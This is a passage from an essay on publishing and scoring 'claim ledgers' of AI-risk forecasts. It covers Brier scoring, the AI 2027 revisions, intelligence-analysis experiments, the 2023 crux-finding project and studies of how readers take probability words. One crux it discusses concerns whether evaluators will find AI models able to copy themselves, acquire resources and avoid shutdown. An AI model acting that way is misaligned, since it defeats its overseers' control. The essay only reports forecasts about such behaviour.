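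Even when nobody selects which claims to score, a scorer can be generous about ambiguous outcomes. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave each of five AI achievements about an 80% chance of happening that year and each of five harder ones about 20%. One of the harder ones was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls the prediction ambiguous but beaten "in spirit". At 0.20, the prediction has a Brier score of 0.64 if it came true and 0.04 if it did not, so the interpretation of one word can affect the score more than a good deal of forecasting skill.

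### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story of AI development month by month from mid-2025, ending in superhuman AI. They have since graded their own predictions more thoroughly than most forecasters do. The scenario describes one possible path and gives few probabilities, so it cannot have a meaningful Brier score, and they measured the speed of events relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that events are keeping pace, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

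In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the pace at roughly 65%. They added a note in July raising it to about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%.

The total depends on how the predictions are combined. In the February grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category and explained why. But an author who chooses the method after seeing the results can move the grade by 20 points, so a ledger should include its scoring rule from the day it opens.

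Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain one of the misses. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found that at most about 84% of the problems were sound, so no model could have reached 85% by solving only those. The authors also expected one American company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but they put the actual lead at zero to two months. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened by August.

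They have also published their changes of mind. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
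| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that these medians had drifted toward later dates during 2025 before they "snapped back" in early 2026.

The latest revision is the largest. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than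 a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

That admission is more useful to readers than the new date, because it shows how badly the old model did on a specific question and comes with a list of possible reasons. The revision came out within weeks of METR's assessment, which is some evidence that a public record can help people update quickly. But nobody knows yet whether the revision was right. METR's own range for the overall speedup was 1.3 to 3, so the team moved its forecast a long way on one uncertain estimate and may have to move it back.

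The record is needlessly hard to follow because the milestones keep changing. Different updates emphasize a superhuman coder, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some earlier ones did not. Each change has a sensible reason, but a ledger would keep the old claim open alongside the new one.

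Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also raised its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, close to the illustrative ledger's 0.285. The odds rose by a factor of a little over 2. The post calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so a second look on another day might have produced different numbers.

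### Claims that nobody can score in time

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". If AI permanently disempowers humanity, nobody will be able to use the score. If it doesn't, an author who gave the event a probability of 0.10 and one who gave it 0.001 will both look right, but the decisions that depended on the difference will have been made long before.

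Very small probabilities are hard to score even when the event is survivable. To rule out a 1% yearly chance of a serious escape at the usual 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 299 independent years of operation without one. Some claims also become untestable. If claim B turns out false, nobody will learn whether developers would have let highly capable agents run research undirected, because those agents won't exist. And if a developer cancels a dangerous training run, the record won't show whether it would have caused a disaster.

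There is little evidence that an author's accuracy on short-term questions can stand in for a score on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100. Even if an author has an excellent record on benchmarks, readers need other evidence to trust that author about extinction. More questions settle in 2030, when we can check whether medium-term accuracy is a better guide.

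Scoring the earlier steps of the argument is more useful, because the conclusion depends on them. By 2028, people can check whether agents matched human researchers and whether developers gave up control of the research, even though nobody will be able to settle whether AI will eventually disempower humanity. If both claims fail, the argument is weaker, whatever the author's general record.

An author can also check consistency without waiting for an outcome. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, and the average probabilities for the two added up to 110% instead of 100%. A ledger's author could ask one group how likely developers are to let agents run research undirected, and another group how likely developers are to keep people in charge. A total of 110% would show that the wording was inflating both answers.

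The revisions provide one more check, the sum of the squared changes in a claim's probability, including the last jump to 0 or 1. For an author who updates correctly, this sum averages p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For claim B, that is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. An author who never revised the claim would make a single jump, whose square is the Brier score and also averages 0.24.

Suppose an author moves B from 0.60 to 0.80, then to 0.50, back to 0.80 and back to 0.50. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.31 before the outcome is known. One claim can exceed its expected total by chance, but if most claims in a ledger do, the author is probably reacting to noise. This test works even for claims that won't be settled for decades, although an author could pass it by reacting sensibly to the wrong evidence.

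### A ledger scored by hand

Suppose it is January 2029. In mid-2027, agents passed both the engineering test for claim A and the repeat of Epoch AI's test for claim B, so the author raised A to 0.99 and B to 0.82. Developers had not adopted the approval rule in C's trigger by the end of 2027, so the author raised C to 0.54. By the deadline, A and B had come true, but C was false because developers had kept people in charge of research.

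The simplest score uses only the first entries. A fairer one averages the Brier score over the two years, so an author gets credit for being right sooner. Claim B stood at 0.60 for six months and at 0.82 for the next 18, so its average score is 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.0324 = 0.064.

| Claim (illustrative) | First entry | Revised entry | Outcome | Score of first entry | Score averaged over two years |
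|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 from July 2027 | True | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.82 from July 2027 | True | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.54 from January 2028 | False | 0.250 | 0.271 |
| Mean | | | | 0.138 | 0.112 |

Updating improved the mean score from 0.138 to 0.112, and all of the gain came from A and B. The critic who gave C only 0.20 would have scored 0.04 on it, far better than the author, though one outcome is weak evidence that the critic understands developers better. If B had been false, the author would have had to mark C as void, because counting it as a correct forecast of "no" would reward the author for a question nobody could test.

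The triggers could be scored by the end of 2027, a year before the claims themselves settled. The author had given the triggers chances of 0.09, 0.44 and 0.30, and only the second, the one for B, fired. Their scores are 0.008, 0.314 and 0.090, an average of 0.137.

Three rows are too few to test calibration. It takes roughly 100 independent claims to distinguish an author whose 0.60 claims come true 60% of the time from one whose 0.60 claims come true half the time. AI claims tend to succeed or fail together, so the number needed is higher. Authors would have to pool many ledgers to reach it, which is a good reason to record probabilities and outcomes in a common format.

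Scoring the three rows separately shows where the argument went wrong. The probability of the conclusion began at 0.285 and rose to 0.99 × 0.82 × 0.54 = 0.44 after the revisions. Because the conclusion proved false, its score worsened from 0.08 to 0.19. Someone who had tracked only that probability would have concluded that the author updated in the wrong direction. The separate rows show that the author read the evidence about agents correctly but misjudged the developers.

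## Whether itemizing changes the minds of those who argue

Scoring a ledger shows how good its author's judgments were, but not whether they would have been worse without the ledger. The studies in this section tested only things that resemble parts of a published ledger, such as a grid for weighing evidence or a list of questions that might change someone's mind.

A ledger could help the people who argue over it by making their probabilities more accurate, bringing those probabilities closer together, or making it clearer why they differ. The evidence is strongest for clarifying why people disagree and weak for bringing their probabilities closer together. The methods that make forecasters more accurate are training, practice and accountability, not setting out an argument in a table.

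### A worksheet that did not help analysts

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that intelligence agencies teach, is the closest thing to a ledger that researchers have tested in a controlled experiment. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count toward the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. A hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and one of −2 therefore ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and a single −1.

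David Mandel, who had earlier scored the Canadian intelligence forecasts, and his colleagues tested ACH on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH and used it on the task. The others worked however they liked and got the training afterward.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 traits was in it, such as speaking a certain language, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

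| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points | 0 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each trait and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Random numbers would have had an average error of 33 points. The experiment found no benefit to accuracy from ACH. The analysts who used it did somewhat worse than the others on the first two measures, but with 25 people in each group, chance could explain the differences.

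The last row matters most for ledgers. The ACH group was much better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but the members who were best at this were no more accurate than the rest of the group. In the other group, members who were better at recognizing useful evidence were also more accurate. The researchers had not predicted this difference and wanted to see it replicated. If it holds up, an author could grade the evidence for a claim very well and still give the claim an inaccurate probability.

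Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. ACH also ignores supporting evidence, whereas likelihood ratios count evidence on both sides, so the result may be due more to ACH's scoring rule than to itemizing. But agencies adopted ACH because it seemed sensible, and a US government handbook called it highly effective without citing any evidence. Claim ledgers also seem sensible, which is only weak evidence that they work.

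Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their sum, so that they added up to 100%, helped more than the grid did. It cut the average error from 23 points to 13. Part of this gain was mechanical, since a similar correction reduced the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts reduced the error further, and averaging as few as three analysts gave much of the available improvement.

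A ledger's author can borrow this check. The argument in the illustrative ledger can end in four ways:

- Claim A fails (0.05).
- A holds but B fails (0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38).
- A and B hold but C fails (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.285).
- All three hold (0.285).

These probabilities add up to 1. If the author estimates the probabilities of the four endings without looking at the ledger, and they add up to 1.4, at least one estimate is too high.

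Prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, also rely on pooling. One study concluded that a market inside the US intelligence community forecast more accurately than traditional analysis. Mandel (2019) favors pooling but thinks readers should be "somewhat skeptical" of that conclusion, and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explained the gain.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

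*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to itemize the dispute over AI risk. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

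The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarize each other's views. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made quick forecasts on the best 33.

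Over the project, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth, but probably little of that was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Only one of the six cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. The project had no control group, so nobody knows how much participants would have changed their estimates without it.

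Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock well. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

To measure how much a crux mattered, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each person how probable it was and how they would estimate the overall risk if it came true. They then calculated what the person's estimate would be if it did not. The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

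For example, a skeptic given the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant given the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reached that conclusion, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it did not, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Their combined forecast gave that conclusion a 22% chance, so the expected gap was 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux in the project was therefore expected to narrow the gap by about one point. On Rosenberg and colleagues' own logarithmic measure, the reduction was about 5%.

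If nothing happened, the two would get closer, mainly because Yael would worry less. A positive finding would push them further apart. People who agree on a revision trigger in advance may therefore still disagree after it is met.

The next table gives the median answers for several of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

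| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
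| Two major powers declare war and stay at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would have learned nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. If that is typical, a ledger meant for both sides of this dispute would need conditions for revision from each.

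Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. Mandatory testing and faster American economic growth would not have changed the median person's view in either group. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the answers from 2023 suggest that this should not have moved either group much. Before publishing a list of triggers, an author can likewise estimate how much each one would change the probability, and drop any that would not change it.

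The skeptics' low starting point also limited how far any crux was likely to move their estimates. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 0.10 × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The cruxes covered only seven of the 77 years to 2100, so most of the relevant evidence may arrive later. Better cruxes may also exist that nobody in the project thought of.

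### Whether people update as they said they would

A revision trigger is a prediction about one's own future beliefs, and the project gives reason to doubt such predictions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. But after governments began to pay attention to AI risk, a few concerned participants lowered their estimates substantially because of it. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

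Predictions also changed with the time people spent on them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the risk of existential catastrophe would then be 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting figure. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

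Even people on the same side can expect the same finding to change their views in opposite directions. If METR had found the dangerous abilities, some concerned participants would have worried more because danger was closer, while others would have worried less because evaluators were catching such things in time. An author should therefore write down the reasoning behind a trigger as well as the size of the change, and review it on another day before publishing.

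### Why debate moved so few people

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had already ended in a similar deadlock on a larger scale. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants had four months to talk and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side "materially moved the other's views".

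Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

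A more charitable explanation of the pattern is that some people honestly expect AI to become dangerous only after several decades, so they agree with others about the next few years and disagree about 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain that way, although someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

Scientists who have worked with their critics report somewhat more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such projects. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Few gave up their original theory, but many gained a better idea of when it held and when their opponent's did. The researchers were describing their own open-mindedness, so they may have overstated it.

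Well-chosen evidence can change even stubborn beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI system substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, apparently because its replies addressed each person's own reasons. The effect also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human. But claims about 2100 can't be checked against existing facts the way a conspiracy theory about a past event can. A ledger seems more likely to produce agreement on claims we can already test, such as what AI agents can do today.

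### Finding out where people differ

The 2023 project explained the disagreement much better than it reduced it. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

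They differed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Much of this disagreement came from different views of what counts as good evidence. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, and the concerned group distrusted comparisons with past technologies.

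Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both projects, have also found agreement that the extinction figures would not suggest. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The question was about a much smaller disaster than extinction, and nobody had persuaded the superforecasters to worry more about extinction itself.

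Those answers come from the institute's standing panel on AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A published average would hide both, which is a reason to give a range and a note on disagreement beside a probability. In 2026 the panel also began asking people to update forecasts they had made the previous summer, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions could show who revises their forecasts and by how much, which a single survey can't.

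Separating the steps of an argument can also show which new evidence would not settle a dispute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Faster progress would therefore not bring them to agree. Likewise, no test of agents would settle claim C in the illustrative ledger.

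Some disagreements are about definitions or values rather than forecasts. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Probabilities suit factual and causal claims. But people who mean different things by "undirected research" need to agree on a definition first, and people with different values may never agree, however much evidence they see.

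Itemizing can even uncover disagreement nobody had noticed. Suppose a second critic accepts 0.95 for claim A but gives B 0.40 and C 0.75. The product is 0.285, the same as the author's. They would seem to agree completely, although the critic is more doubtful about the agents and less doubtful that developers would release them. If a test showed that B was true, the author's probability for the conclusion would rise to about 0.48 and the critic's to about 0.71.

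### What has made forecasters more accurate

Brief training has some of the best evidence behind it. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a module that took less than an hour and was tested over four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group, which would lower a score of 0.20 to roughly 0.18 or 0.19. Practice also helped, largely independently of a forecaster's cognitive ability. Friedman's two-minute warning about overconfidence also improved scores, which suggests that even very short lessons are worthwhile. An author could take such a course before filling in the probability column.

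Requiring people to argue against themselves may also help. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that people naturally find reasons for the explanation they favor but can produce contrary reasons when required to. A condition for revision that gives a new probability for each possible result imposes this requirement, because the author has to describe evidence that would lower the probability as well as evidence that would raise it.

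Good forecasters also tend to revise often and by small amounts. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported this pattern in more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes. The evidence is mostly correlational, and the best forecasters also looked at more information, so an author who only revises more often can't expect the same accuracy.

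The finding is still awkward for revision triggers, which produce rare, large changes. The trigger for claim B moves it from 0.60 to 0.82 or 0.43, and an author who waited for it would resemble the weaker forecasters. Suppose five smaller pieces of news arrive over the year, each 1.2 times as probable if B is true as if it is false. Updating on each one would raise B from 0.60 to 0.79 in steps of 0.03 to 0.04. An author who ignored them because none met a threshold would still be at 0.60. This is another reason to check regularly for news that no trigger covers.

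How well people forecast also depends on what they are judged on. Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month tournament to be judged on their accuracy, on their reasoning, on both or on neither. Those who were judged forecast better than those who were not. Being judged on accuracy helped more than being judged on reasoning, and its advantage grew over time. But people judged on their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which made those who read it more accurate.

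An author who publishes reasons and later scores the probabilities is in much the same position as the people judged on both their reasoning and their accuracy. For claims about extinction, readers can judge only the reasoning, so the author loses the incentive that improved accuracy most. These are also the claims on which the two sides disagree most.

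## How readers respond to graded claims

A reader may understand that claim B has a probability of 0.60 and low-grade evidence, trust the entry's author and still learn nothing from it. Comprehension here means understanding what the author meant, trust means considering the figure or its author reliable, and updating means changing one's own probability for B by the right amount in response to new evidence. The experiments below mostly measured comprehension, trust and willingness to act. None gave readers new evidence and scored how their probabilities changed, and none used claims about AI risk.

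### What readers take the words to mean

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read sentences from an IPCC climate report and say what probability its authors had in mind. Some people saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the probability word in each sentence.

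| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The last row matters most for AI risk, where authors often want to describe a small chance of a catastrophe. When the sentence gave no number, half the readers took a phrase meaning "under 10%" to mean a third or more. Double negatives in some sentences, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent, may have made this worse. But even when the sentence included the range, the median reading was 17%, above the range.

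The separate table of definitions helped only a little. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. For the four terms above, both figures fell within the IPCC's range 6% of the time without the table and 14% with it. An author who uses probability words should print the number at every use, because a key at the front of the document will not change how most readers interpret them.

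*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in an international survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numbers improved understanding and made the terms' meanings more similar across languages, which would help governments reading a ledger in translation.

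Another solution is to define probability words the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood such scales better than those of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence bodies. Budescu reports that in British and Australian samples, readers' estimates matched the new definitions about 40% of the time, versus 26% for the IPCC's. Most estimates still didn't match, so better definitions are a poor substitute for numbers.

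### Whether numbers make readers reckless

If ledgers mainly signal rigor, precise figures may make readers too willing to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with officials at two American military colleges and people recruited online. Participants read about proposed actions, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. They were randomly assigned to see the probabilities as either words or percentages.

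| Participants and scenarios | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|
| National War College, all scenarios | −0.10 |
| Online participants, all scenarios | −0.45 |
| National War College, hostage raid with middling odds | −0.92 |
| Air University, same raid | −0.81 |
| Online participants, same raid | −0.98 |

Numbers did not consistently increase support in any scenario. The first result in the table is small enough to be due to chance, but all three groups became clearly more cautious about the hostage raid with middling odds. At Air University, numbers also raised officials' support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes in that group were about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

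Readers who saw numbers may have been more cautious partly because they could multiply them. In the numerical version, the hostages had a 65% chance of being at the site, and soldiers had an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were. The chance of a rescue was therefore 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. Someone who read "likely" and "very likely" could not do that calculation and might have thought the odds were much better. Friedman and colleagues leave the cause open, and readers may instead dislike basing a decision on numbers. Confusion is less likely, because people who saw numbers were no less confident in their decisions.

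In these scenarios, acting was the risky choice. With AI, releasing a powerful model and restricting one can both look risky, so it's hard to predict whether numbers would make officials more cautious about releasing models or about restricting them.

Numbers did cause a problem when people had to produce their own. In a second experiment, participants judged statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who chose from seven phrases. Those who used percentages also gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 points away from 50% instead of 19. The gap in scores fell to 6% or 8% when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently, and there was no significant gap among the better-scoring half of participants.

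If a website invites readers to add their own probabilities to a ledger, some entries will therefore probably be overconfident. Before readers enter a probability, the site could show them a short warning like the one that improved officials' scores in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

### How officials use statements of confidence

Readers can also use information about the basis for a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the National War College three proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and limits on air travel after a report of a terrorist plot. Each came with one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and with analysts' statements about how much reliable evidence they had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. The researchers varied all four at random.

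Every item affected the officials' answers to at least two of four questions about each proposal. Probability, disagreement and the prospect of a changed estimate had statistically significant effects on support for acting, while the effect of reliable evidence fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Evidence mattered most when officials judged how hard the action would be to defend to the public.

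The next table shows average support for gathering more information before deciding, on a seven-point scale.

| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagreed little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When analysts mostly agreed, officials were 0.88 points more willing to wait if the estimate could change, which is sensible. But when the estimate was unlikely to change, disagreement alone made them 0.70 points more willing to wait. They may have hoped the analysts would settle their differences. In a real crisis, such a delay could do harm without producing any new information.

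Row C of the illustrative ledger covers whether developers let agents run research undirected. The author gives it 0.50, a critic gives it 0.20, and neither expects to learn much about it in the next year. An official who saw only the disagreement might postpone a decision to wait for an answer that is unlikely to come soon. Whoever writes the note on disagreement should therefore say what would settle it and when, or that nothing is likely to settle it soon.

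Readers without special training can probably understand these distinctions too, since the 1,000 people Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited online could make them in their own forecasts. But this is only indirect evidence that the public could understand a ledger, because rating one's own forecast is easier than interpreting someone else's.

### How stated uncertainty and low grades affect trust

Authors sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with 5,780 people in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, on its own, with a numerical range around it, or with a sentence saying that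 it could be "somewhat higher or lower".

The table combines the four online experiments. It gives effects in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Compared with the figure alone | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a numerical range barely reduced readers' trust, but describing the uncertainty in words considerably reduced their trust in the figure. On the BBC's site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the extra uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less.

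Some loss of trust can be reasonable. In the first experiment, the range extended only about 5% on either side of the estimate, but readers of the sentence had to guess what "somewhat" meant. Those who imagined a larger error had good reason to trust the figure less. But when the researchers added only the word "estimated", readers did not see the figure as any more uncertain.

Even numerical ranges may need an explanation. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the stated uncertainty in an unemployment figure, readers did not find the figure significantly more or less uncertain, perhaps because they did not know what counted as a wide range. In the climate experiment, however, narrower printed ranges led readers to give narrower ranges themselves. People can apparently repeat a range without knowing whether it is unusually wide, so a ledger should include that information.

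People with negative views of immigration trusted official migration figures less than others did, but they reacted to stated uncertainty in much the same way. This is encouraging for a dispute as divided as AI risk. However, the experiments used figures about the past and present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

A grade for the evidence can also change what people believe about the claim. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no label (by 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection was less effective (by 0.19 standard deviations).

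Since the information was otherwise the same, people who saw no label seem to have assumed that the evidence was better than "low". An author who leaves out a low grade may therefore gain more trust than the evidence deserves.

The lower rating for effectiveness is the closest any of these results comes to updating, and it points to a problem for ledgers. Readers can reasonably doubt a benefit estimated from weak studies, but a ledger's author has already considered the weak evidence when giving claim B a probability of 0.60. A reader who sees "low" and cuts the figure to 0.50 for that reason alone counts the weakness twice.

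A low grade should instead lead readers to give the author's figure less weight relative to their own. Someone who thought B had a probability of 0.80 before reading the ledger should stay closer to 0.80 than if the evidence had been strong. The low grade therefore gives that reader a reason to hold a higher probability than the author's.

### A low-confidence judgment in the news

In January 2025, the CIA said "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. The announcement combined a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, which ODNI forbids in analytic products. It also gave no number, so "more likely" could have meant 51% or 90%.

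The Associated Press put the low confidence in its headline, while The New York Times's headline said only that the CIA now favored the lab leak theory and left the confidence level to the article. The agency had previously taken no side, and its new position came from a fresh analysis of existing intelligence. People who saw only the Times headline could easily have thought that the CIA had found strong new evidence. A ledger's record of changes could have listed the reason as "same evidence, new analysis".

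The label "low confidence" was also too vague to show how much the agencies disagreed. In 2021, four other intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council had judged, also with low confidence, that natural exposure was the more likely origin. The two sides might have given a research-related origin probabilities of 55% and 45%, which would be near agreement, or of 90% and 10%, which would be a serious conflict. An official would want to know which.

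### Laying out the ledger for readers

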